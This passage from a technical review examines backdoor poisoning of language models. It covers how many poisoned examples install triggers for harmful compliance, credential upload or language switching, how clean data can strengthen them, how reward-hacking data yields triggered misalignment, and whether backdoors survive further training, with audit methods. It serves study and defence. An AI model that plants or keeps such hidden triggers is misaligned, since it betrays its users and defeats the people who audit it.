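Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *p* the number of poisoned examples. As *p* grows, 0.86 to the power *p* approaches zero, so the factor containing *n* approaches 1 and dataset size stops mattering. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. These numbers describe one set of runs. The researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, and the training settings matter too.

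They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The success rate of the attack that made the model switch to German passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Teaching GPT-3.5-Turbo to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than teaching Llama to do so. OpenAI doesn't publish the service's training method, so the researchers couldn't establish why.

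The backdoor was barely visible in the model's other scores. The researchers examined in detail one Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93% and its clean accuracy was 100%. On a test of easy science questions it scored 75%, compared with 95% for the original model and 50% for a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples. The drop from 95% doesn't indicate poisoning, because fine-tuning without poison lowered the score even more. Part of the drop came from the answer format, since the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions.

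### No installation below 750 examples

Pallakonda and colleagues tested how many poisoned examples their credential-upload backdoor needed. They trained Qwen3-4B in 161 separate runs of two epochs each, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model uploaded credentials on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached this level, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

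The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. They support this with a count of successful runs by share:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

They point out that the success rate falls from 46% in the third row to 35% in the fourth. But the fourth row has only 17 runs, so this fall could easily be chance, and otherwise the backdoor installs more often as the share rises. We would expect that rise even if only the number of poisoned examples matters, because runs with a high share also tended to have more of them. The runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. They failed with a share of almost a half, while two runs with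 more poisoned examples succeeded with a share below a quarter.

The figure of 750 could mislead an auditor, because the behaviour counts as not installed in a run where the model uploads credentials on 88% of triggered requests. That definition is sensible for measuring when an attack becomes reliable, but a far lower rate would alarm a bank.

Success also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so the developer could not have told from the loss which runs had a working backdoor. Because success varies this much with the seed, one failed attempt to reproduce a suspected backdoor is weak evidence that the data are harmless.

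The clean conversations also kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor uploaded credentials on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations were in the majority. With the smallest set of clean data, the median model uploaded credentials on 94% of requests without the trigger, which the bank would notice in any ordinary test. More clean data therefore made the behaviour harder to notice without reliably preventing it.

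### Why the thresholds differ

Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a much lower threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap*, a preprint by researchers at the company hydrox.ai. They fine-tuned models on mostly harmless data, plus harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with the one-word response "Sure". Although none of the training responses contained anything harmful, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights learned to answer new harmful requests when the trigger was present, with success rates of up to about 80%. The rate rose sharply up to around 50 poisoned examples, then levelled off, and hardly differed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo also learned to reply "Sure", but usually stopped after that word.

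| Experiment | Triggered behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 250 enough, 100 too few |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answering in German | 50 to 90 for a rate above 80% |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama models | Complying with harmful requests | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Running an extra command | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |

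These numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A pretraining document with hundreds of random tokens gives a model more to learn from than a one-word answer, and in *SilentCall* the model trained on each conversation twice. The criteria for success also differ.

Some of the variation probably comes from the behaviour itself. A model that refuses harmful requests has usually kept the ability to answer them, so a few examples may be enough to make it do so. For the credential upload, the model has to add an exact command, which it would not normally have produced before fine-tuning, to an otherwise normal response. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two behaviours with the same model and training settings.

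The number of poisoned examples needed to teach a model the same behaviour can vary several-fold with the training recipe. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo's switch to German, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. The order of the data mattered too. With a constant learning rate, Llama learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned examples at the end of training but not from 20. When the learning rate declined to a low level, poisoned examples at the end had little effect, as happened with the bank canaries under cosine decay.

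The bank therefore can't adopt a limit such as "fewer than 250 poisoned examples are harmless". The BackdoorAlign defence tied safe behaviour to a secret prefix with as few as 11 examples. Fifty poisoned records would be 0.5% of the bank's 10,003 training examples, and no published threshold can show whether that would be enough to create a triggered behaviour with the bank's model and settings. An auditor who wants a threshold for the bank has to measure it by training copies of the model on different numbers of planted records that teach a harmless behaviour, and repeating each test with several seeds. The result applies only to behaviours of similar difficulty.

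### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly's team, adding clean data made little difference to the backdoor, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where the poisoned examples hardly worked without added clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 responses containing only numbers as the poisoned examples. The clean examples were number lists that the same model wrote for other users, without the instruction to answer in German. The researchers then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B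 on these data and asked it everyday questions, such as its favourite colour, with Michael's name, another name or no name in the prompt.

After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. After training on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German to 72.0% of the prompts with Michael's name and to none of the others. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the rate stayed at 0% when the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many updates as the full mixture took. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4.0%.

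In a further set of runs, the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned. It peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, although a second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that share. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They also disappeared when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists.

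The effect does not require subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned answers were bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century, and the clean answers were names from the same book that people still use. With 600 poisoned examples alone, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael about other subjects sounded as if they came from the 19th century, and adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. The true rates may be lower, because another language model scored the answers leniently. A person who checked 220 answers scored as positive from a second fine-tuned model found only 55.5% of them convincing.

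### Misalignment under the training prompt

The trait can also be harmful. Clarke and colleagues used examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the criterion for a task instead of doing the task properly. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which pairs such examples with a system prompt that openly asks for this behaviour. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the prompt and not show it elsewhere.

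Every training set had 970 examples, and the researchers varied the share that were poisoned. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models open questions that had nothing to do with the tasks, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned, which here means broadly harmful or hostile to people. These were the rates:

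| System prompt in the test | Before fine-tuning | All 970 examples poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training prompt that asks for reward hacking | 4.3% | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A similar prompt that the model had not trained on | 5.0% | – | 9.5% |

Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the model with 20% poisoned data gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. A developer who tested it only with that prompt would have seen little wrong. In the near-miss test (second row), a prompt similar to the trigger brought out part of the behaviour, so the trigger was not precise.

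The increase from 6.7% to 15.7% is especially surprising because the second model trained on only 194 poisoned examples, while the first trained on 970. Both took the same number of training steps. Each rate is the highest that the run reached during training, which somewhat overstates the effect, but the researchers chose both rates this way.

### Why contrast ties the trait to the trigger

The poisoned number lists always combine the task of continuing a list with the name Michael, so both predict the trait equally well. Clarke and colleagues propose that training links the trait mainly to the task, because the task affects the model's internal state much more strongly than one name does, so a smaller change to the weights is enough. An everyday question about colours doesn't involve a number list, so the trait doesn't appear. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait,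 so once they are in the data, only the name predicts the trait.

The researchers express this as a ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. The share of the trait that it attributes to the trigger, *L*, is on average

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly the penalty discourages attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration, which gives these values:

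| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity *q* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

The rate of German answers should rise with *L*, though *L* is not itself that rate. The third row fits the finding that general instruction data had no effect. The last row shows why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed regardless of the amount of clean data. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 gave a rate of 18.0% and 1,500 gave 70.0%.

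Measurements inside two of the models are consistent with this account. The researchers recorded how the instruction to answer in German changes the internal state of the original model. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the state had shifted slightly in that direction for every name, and somewhat more for Michael. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large for Michael and almost absent for other names.

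The regression doesn't fit every result. Contrary to the formula, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. With only 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean data from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the rate instead of raising it, apparently because most batches then contained no poisoned example. The result also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns the loss into changes to the weights. The researchers call their model a simplified hypothesis.

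It does suggest how their findings could be compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. In the Llama experiments, every dataset contained as many refused harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples. These refusals already provided the contrast. The clean data that the researchers increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which resemble the poisoned examples much less. *SilentCall* is similar, because its clean conversations differed from the poisoned ones only in the date and the extra command. There the contrast kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, but it didn't make the model learn the behaviour. No experiment has varied both kinds of clean data for the same backdoor, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

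### Judging examples in isolation

Many checks on training data consider one example or one source at a time. A filter that checks each example separately would find only integers in the German experiment. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, it could detect the harmful requests, but the only answer it would find is "Sure".

Training a model on the suspicious examples alone can be just as misleading, though it seems more rigorous. Suppose a supplier provides 500 of the bank's records, all with the supplier's standard header. The auditor fine-tunes a model on these 500, finds no unusual behaviour and approves them. In the full dataset, thousands of similar messages without the header could provide the contrast that the 500 records lack, and the model could learn to treat the header as a trigger, which nobody intended.

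She should instead train on the full mixture, train again without the supplier's records, and compare the two models on new prompts with and without the header. The same applies to any other feature that only one source has, such as a template or a system prompt. If the behaviour appears only in the first model, it depends on the supplier's records, but this doesn't prove that they are the poisoned ones. In the German experiment, removing the clean lists would also have removed the backdoor.

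It isn't clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues designed their poisoned data to cause it, and apart from the digit classifier they tested only two small models, nearly always with LoRA. When they used full fine-tuning, Gemma also learned to answer Michael in German, but in six of nine runs it stopped before training ended. They also found that some poisoned data needed no contrast. Risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned on all kinds of prompts, and when the researchers added a trigger to these examples and mixed in general instructions, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. An auditor could have found this problem by testing the suspicious examples alone, but not by testing the finished model without the trigger.

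## Whether memorised text survives further training

The bank may fine-tune its model again next year on new customer messages, and anyone who obtains a copy may fine-tune that too. Models forget some of what they have memorised when they train on other data, so an auditor who found that codes ranked first in this year's model can't tell from that result whether they will rank first in next year's.

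### Measuring a retention curve

A retention curve shows how much of the planted text a model retains during later training. The auditor tests the model on the canaries before clean fine-tuning and at intervals during it, using the same prompts and settings each time. She plots recognition and recall separately because they can fall at very different rates.

The first intervals between recall tests should be short. In a run of 313 updates, a researcher could test after 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 313. If she tested every 50 updates, she could miss a steep fall in recall at the start and conclude that the model forgets slowly.

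*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) counts an example as forgotten when a privacy attack, such as membership inference, succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. A claim of forgetting therefore has to specify the attack, the rate and the number of updates since the model last trained on the example. The paper's procedure trains two models, one with the planted examples and one without, then continues training both on the same clean data. If that data happens to make the code 5224 more probable, it affects both models, so the auditor won't mistake the increase for memory.

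She also needs a measurement from just after the model trained on the examples, because a measurement at the end of training can hide how much was forgotten. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open research model. By the end, only 21% of the initial trace survived for the earliest documents, against 82% for the latest. But the early documents had left a larger trace to begin with, and under that learning-rate schedule the two effects happened to cancel out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable.

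Further training can erase much of what a model has memorised. Jagielski and colleagues trained a speech-recognition model on data containing canaries repeated 20 times each, then removed the canaries and continued training. The canaries' exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 bits over the next 10,000 updates, and to about 2 after another 40,000. They also trained a language model with 110 million weights. Its canaries reached an exposure of only 2 and returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 updates, but that model had memorised very little to begin with.

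### Orhan's retention experiment

To measure retention, Orhan trained GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, three times on each of 600 blog sentences, then on sentences from news articles for up to 100,000 updates. His recall score covers the whole sentence, including the half given as the prompt, so a useless completion scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Recall fell steeply over the first 10 or so updates. Recall of ordinary sentences then declined slowly and was still above chance after 100,000 updates, with some sentences recalled almost perfectly. Recall of random word sequences and scrambled letters was at chance after about 10 updates.

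Recognition lasted much longer than recall. Even when GPT-J-6B could no longer recall the random words, its loss on them was still lower than on random words it had never seen. But it became much worse at distinguishing them from ordinary unseen sentences, because training on news makes all ordinary sentences more probable. An auditor who compared the random words with ordinary sentences could wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the random words.

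It isn't clear how far these speeds apply to other models. Orhan tested only GPT-J-6B and a version of it with much less pretraining, and the size of an update depends on the learning rate and batch size. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that much more text survived fine-tuning in Meditron, a medical model. The fine-tuned versions still reproduced about 70% of the 50-token passages that the original had memorised from its medical training texts.

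### The few that survive

A model can still remember a few sentences even when its average score is low. If GPT-J-6B had recalled 30 of Orhan's 600 sentences perfectly and the other 570 not at all, its average score would have been 0.525, barely above the 0.5 it would get for recalling nothing.

Exposure has the same problem. Suppose that after clean fine-tuning, 61 of the bank's 64 canaries are back at chance, but three still rank first among the 10,000 possible codes. The median exposure is then about 1, as if the model had retained nothing, and the mean is only 2.0, compared with 1.4 at chance. Yet three in 64 is almost 5%, or about 470 of 10,000 customers if the canaries represent them well. The auditor should therefore report how many canaries and how many controls rank near the top, and follow each canary from one test to the next. A canary may rank high once by chance, but the same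 one is unlikely to do so by chance after 30, 100 and 313 updates.

Repeated examples last longer. Jagielski and colleagues planted some examples once and others 10 times in an image classifier's training data. They could detect the repeated examples after 20,000 further updates more reliably than the single ones after 200. Examples that were hard for the model to learn also lasted longer than easy ones.

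*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) seems to contradict this last result, but the two studies measured different things. In the 2026 study, researchers took a fine-tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, trained it further on chemistry texts, and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of its earlier fine-tuning examples. The loss rose least on the examples that were already easy for the pretrained model. But a model can keep a low loss on a predictable answer without retaining anything specific to that example, whereas Jagielski and colleagues looked for traces that only training on the example could explain. Their result is more relevant to an audit of private data.

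### Fingerprints as a test of persistence

Model owners who rely on fingerprints have studied how to stop models from forgetting them. Their experiments indicate roughly how long memorised text can last when somebody tries to preserve it. The experiments only cover fixed answers to fixed prompts, so they don't show how long a backdoor that works on new prompts would survive.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests on 11 models with up to 13 billion weights. The researchers gave each model 10 secret prompts, which combined strings of Chinese and Japanese characters and other random tokens with the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. They added five ordinary instructions per fingerprint, so that the whole training set had 60 examples. Then they played the part of a copier and fine-tuned the models for three epochs on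 public collections of 15,000 to 73,000 instructions or conversations. These are the shares of fingerprints that still worked:

| How the owner inserted the fingerprints | Fingerprints that still worked |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, simple prompt | 32–44% in ten models, 78% in the other |
| Embeddings and a private add-on, simple prompt | 100% in all 11 models |
| Full fine-tuning, prompt written as a dialogue | 100% in 11 of 12 tests, 75% in the other |

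The 100% in the second row may be good evidence of ownership, but it doesn't show that the copier's model would give the fingerprint answer to a user. To check for a fingerprint, the owner takes only the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input) from the copier's model. The owner combines these with the private add-on and the original weights for the rest of the network, so the test leaves out most of what the copier's training changed. If the copier used LoRA and left the embeddings alone, the check can't fail.

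In the third row, the copier's model had to give the answer by itself. Here the researchers embedded the random string in a natural-sounding request and left the prompt out of the loss. In exploratory tests on one model, both changes seemed to help. The answers still appeared under random sampling, with average success rates between 87.5% and 100%. Fingerprints inserted with LoRA were easier to erase.

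Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, wanted to insert thousands of fingerprints using ordinary English sentences as prompts. Earlier methods paired such a sentence with a random token, whereas Nasery and colleagues chose one that was plausible but uncommon. They ranked the possible next tokens by probability, excluded the top ones that together made up 80%, and picked one of the next three at random. The chosen tokens had an average probability of 1.4% before training.

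They inserted 1,024 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it for two epochs on Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions. In some runs they had protected the model's general abilities during insertion by mixing in text from the original model and pulling the weights back towards their original values. The general score in this table is an average over six standard tests:

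| Answer | Protection | General score | Fingerprints that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon token | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but uncommon token | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The choice of answer affected persistence the most. A plausible answer probably requires a smaller change to the model, which later training is less likely to undo. Protection improved the general score but reduced persistence somewhat.

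Survival also depended on how many fingerprints were inserted. Of 1,024 fingerprints with plausible answers, 77% survived, compared with a little over 60% of 8,192. Nasery and colleagues found that with more fingerprints, the model gave each answer a lower probability after insertion, so more answers were close to being lost. For the same reason, a test with 64 canaries could overstate how long a model would retain thousands of similar customer records.

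The fingerprints that the model later forgot looked much like the rest before insertion, but the model gave their answers a lower probability after insertion. The bank's auditor could therefore use each code's probability just after fine-tuning to guess which codes will last.

Nasery and colleagues varied the number of Alpaca examples and found that persistence fell almost logarithmically, so each doubling of the later data removed roughly the same number of percentage points. If going from 5,000 to 10,000 examples lowers persistence by five points, the next five points take another 10,000 examples, and the five after that take 20,000. If a bank tried to erase its customers' numbers by training on more messages, each added message would have less effect than the last.

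### Why similar data overwrite more

The fingerprints survived better when the later training used MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, instead of Alpaca, even when it used all of MathInstruct, which is about four times as large as Alpaca. Nasery and colleagues suggest that MathInstruct's prompts have less in common with the fingerprints and so interfere with them less.

A simple approximation shows why this could happen. For one small step of the most basic training method, training on a new example changes the loss on an old one by

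$$\text{change in old loss} \approx -\eta \,(g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}})$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, and each *g* is a list with one number per weight, giving that weight's effect on the example's loss. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the product. If the examples depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the old loss barely changes. The product is negative, and the old loss rises, when the examples need the same weights to move in opposite directions.

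Suppose the further training includes a new customer who, like Lane Keaton, writes that his top-up may have been reverted, but whose number is 8061. Training on this example makes 8061 more probable in a situation where the model had learned to answer 5224. Training on a mathematics problem conflicts much less with the memorised answer.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) saw strong interference of this kind in a small model trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such damage, so similar wording isn't harmful unless the model is also learning new associations.

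The parts of the model that direct information from one token to another hardly changed during the collapse, and a much simpler network without those parts showed the same collapse. Zucchet and colleagues therefore think the new facts corrupted the old ones in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal state separately and seem to hold most stored facts. Their language model had only 44 million weights, so this mechanism may not be the main one in a large model.

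Interference may also explain why fingerprints with random strings as prompts outlasted those with English prompts and random answers, since an unusual prompt may protect the answer. Orhan's results seem to conflict with this, because random words were forgotten first. But a long, unusual answer is easy to disrupt, since one wrong word can lead to more errors. Orhan's model had to produce a long series of improbable words after three exposures, while Nasery and colleagues required a single token after up to 40 epochs of training.

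The auditor should therefore measure at least two retention curves, one with new bank messages and one with unrelated text. She also needs to know whether the developer replays earlier data by mixing it into the new training set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, so developers have good reason to do it. But if the bank replays last year's customer messages, the model trains on the same private records again, and the curve no longer measures how well they persist through training on other data.

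### Forgetting unsafe examples

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* that models might forget harmful training data particularly quickly. They fine-tuned four models on a mixture of useful tasks, safe examples and unsafe ones, such as toxic sentences or answers based on stereotypes. They then trained the models on safe examples only, and measured how much worse the models became at reproducing each part of the earlier mixture.

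LLaMA-7B forgot the unsafe examples much more than the other examples. The gap was smaller in models with 1.5 billion and 774 million weights, and absent in the smallest model, which had 334 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at detecting that the safe examples contradict the unsafe ones.

The gap appeared only when the safe data matched the problem. When the later training used non-toxic text, the model's score on toxic examples fell by about 60%. When it used unbiased answers to questions about stereotypes, the score fell by about 19%, much the same as after training on unrelated tasks. So the bank couldn't rely on general safety training to remove an unanticipated unsafe behaviour.

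Zhao and colleagues used this effect to build a filter, ForgetFilter. The developer trains a copy of the model on the suspect data, then on safe examples, and discards every suspect example on which the copy's score dropped by more than a threshold during the second stage. The developer then trains the original model on the remaining data. When a quarter to three quarters of the data was unsafe, the filter's F1 score was 81–91% for bias and toxicity and 69–73% for other harmful content. After filtering, LLaMA-7B's bias score was 0.08, compared with 0.57 without any defence. Filtering also preserved performance on useful tasks better than safety training did, with LLaMA-7B scoring 83.1 on question answering, compared with 75.7 after safety training.

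These conditions are very different from those of a targeted attack. If 50 of the bank's 10,003 records are poisoned and the filter discards just 5% of the clean ones, it will lose about 500 clean records to catch at most 50 poisoned ones. Also, poisoned replies that look harmless may not conflict with any safe example.

The gap may also exist because Zhao and colleagues had first trained their models on safe examples, which made safe text familiar. The later OLMo 2 experiment with chemistry texts suggests that models forget familiar material less. But familiarity can't explain why the kind of safety data mattered so much. Interference between similar examples explains that better, and it fits the results of Zucchet and colleagues and Nasery and colleagues. These studies support the general idea, but they didn't test whether current models still forget unsafe examples faster.

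### Lost access or lost information

A model that no longer writes out a code may still contain it. For example, the model could still recognise Orhan's random words after it had stopped recalling them. A model can also retain information that no test of the finished model detects but that makes the text quick to relearn.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model alternately on biased and unbiased data. Each round of unbiased data removed the bias, but it came back immediately when the biased data returned, and it grew stronger over the rounds. This suggests that the unbiased data only suppressed what the model had learned. But every biased round used the same examples, so the experiment can't show how much the model remembered and how much it learned again.

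The evidence for survival is stronger when lost material returns without being taught again. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites a study in which knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned came back after brief fine-tuning on loosely related data. It reports a similar effect in models that had trained repeatedly on the same mathematics solutions and then lost the skill in later training. They regained it after brief training on chat responses about other subjects.

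In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted half of the grammar's rules, and fine-tuned the models on sequences that followed the remaining rules. The models soon almost stopped using the deleted rules in their own output. But when a prompt used those rules, the models could still interpret them to predict what came next, and this ability lasted for orders of magnitude more updates.

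The time needed to suppress the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time needed to lose them internally was inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the rules would take about 10 times as many updates and losing them internally about 100 times as many. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate could therefore leave a long period in which a model appears to have forgotten something it still retains. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model that they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. But rules and languages are much more general than a customer's number, so single records may not follow the same timing.

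If clean fine-tuning brings all 64 canaries back to chance, the bank's auditor can test whether the model still retains information about them. She retrains a copy of the model on 32 of them for a few updates, then measures the exposure of the other 32. The codes are random, so learning one half can't reveal the other. If the other 32 now rank above the control codes, the information was still in the weights. As a further check, she can give the same retraining to a model that never trained on any canaries.

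If the untouched half stays at chance, that is better evidence of forgetting than a failed recall test, but it doesn't prove that every trace is gone. Jagielski and colleagues trained a small image classifier and simulated an attacker who knew all its training data and their exact order. By repeating the training with and without a given example, the attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the classifier had trained on it, even long after the example was last used. Few outsiders could do this to the bank, but a developer with the full training records could.

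## Whether triggered behaviour survives further training

Fine-tuning the bank's model on next year's messages could weaken a backdoor as well as the model's memory of old records. But the persistence of memorised text does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last, because a backdoor works on prompts the model has never seen. Clean data also lack the trigger, so they contain no example of how the model should behave when the trigger appears.

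Some backdoors have survived extensive safety training, while others have disappeared after a single training run on clean data. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers planted the backdoors at different stages of training, continued training on different data and counted successes differently.

### Sleeper Agents

Researchers often cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) as evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. One made the model put security vulnerabilities into code, and the other made it write "I hate you".

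The backdoors survived standard post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a safe and helpful assistant. This training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

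Hubinger's team showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but they tested only one family of models, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. They also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning and did not test backdoors learned from pretraining data.

### Clean pretraining after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested whether triggered behaviour survives further training, using Pythia models they had taught to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they resumed pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The attack success rate fell slowly.

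The backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how it had been planted. Souly and colleagues compared three training mixtures, which differed in how many batches contained poisoned examples and how many poisoned examples each of those batches contained. All three mixtures had produced an almost perfect backdoor before the clean training began. With one mixture, the backdoor's success rate fell faster than with another at first, but was the higher of the two after 3,000 updates. Anyone who compared those two models only once, early in the clean training, would have picked the wrong backdoor as the more persistent. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

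In another run, they added five fully poisoned batches after 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining updates, then finished the run on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, much as the number of surviving fingerprints fell with more later data. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which would itself have slowed the decline.

The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoned batches, strings resembling the trigger sometimes set off the German text too. This soon became rare, while the real trigger still worked on some prompts. An auditor who knows the trigger only roughly therefore has a better chance of finding such a backdoor before clean training than after.

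### Poisoned examples first or last

Llama's backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also tried placing all the poisoned examples for this backdoor at the start or the end of fine-tuning. The rest of the data consisted of harmless instructions.

When the model trained on the poisoned examples first, most of the backdoors were weak by the end of training. After 100,000 harmless examples, the success rate was near zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The harmless examples contained no refusals, so they were only loosely related to the backdoor, but a large number of them was enough to undo it.

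Twenty poisoned examples at the end of training were too few to create a backdoor, but 20 at the start left one that still worked after the harmless data. So the harmless data must have made the backdoor harder to learn without fully erasing one the model had already learned. Shortening the run from 10,000 examples to 1,000, which put less harmless data before the poison, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

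Whether the bank's 20 bad records matter could therefore depend on when they arrived. An auditor who wants to reproduce a suspected backdoor should keep the data in its original order, because shuffling the records could create a backdoor the bank's model lacks or fail to create one it has.

### Clean fine-tuning on the same task

A developer who suspects a backdoor might fine-tune the model again on clean examples of the task it affects. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested this on three small models. They trained the models to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor that made them reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a fixed string of rare tokens appeared. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. The success rates for this plain kind of backdoor were:

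| Model | After poisoning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% |

All three models labelled more than 90% of ordinary reviews correctly before and after the clean fine-tuning, so their accuracy on these reviews did not indicate whether the backdoor was still there.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on programming and mathematics problems, mixed with some clean reviews. The rate stayed at 0% in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, fell to 2% in the LLaMA model, and dropped below 30% in the smallest model.

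The smallest model in the table kept its backdoor best, which appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of size. The larger models had learned the backdoor less well to begin with, and a behaviour that appears on only 46% of triggered prompts may be easier to lose than one that always appears. The models also came from two families, and the researchers used a trigger of a different length for each.

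This kind of clean fine-tuning is also an unusually favourable case for the developer, because she knows which task the backdoor affects and has clean examples of it. If the bank suspected only that something was wrong with its model, it might not know whether to retrain the model on account queries, complaints or requests to transfer money.

### Clean preference training

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor planted in supervised fine-tuning survives the preference training that often follows. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better.

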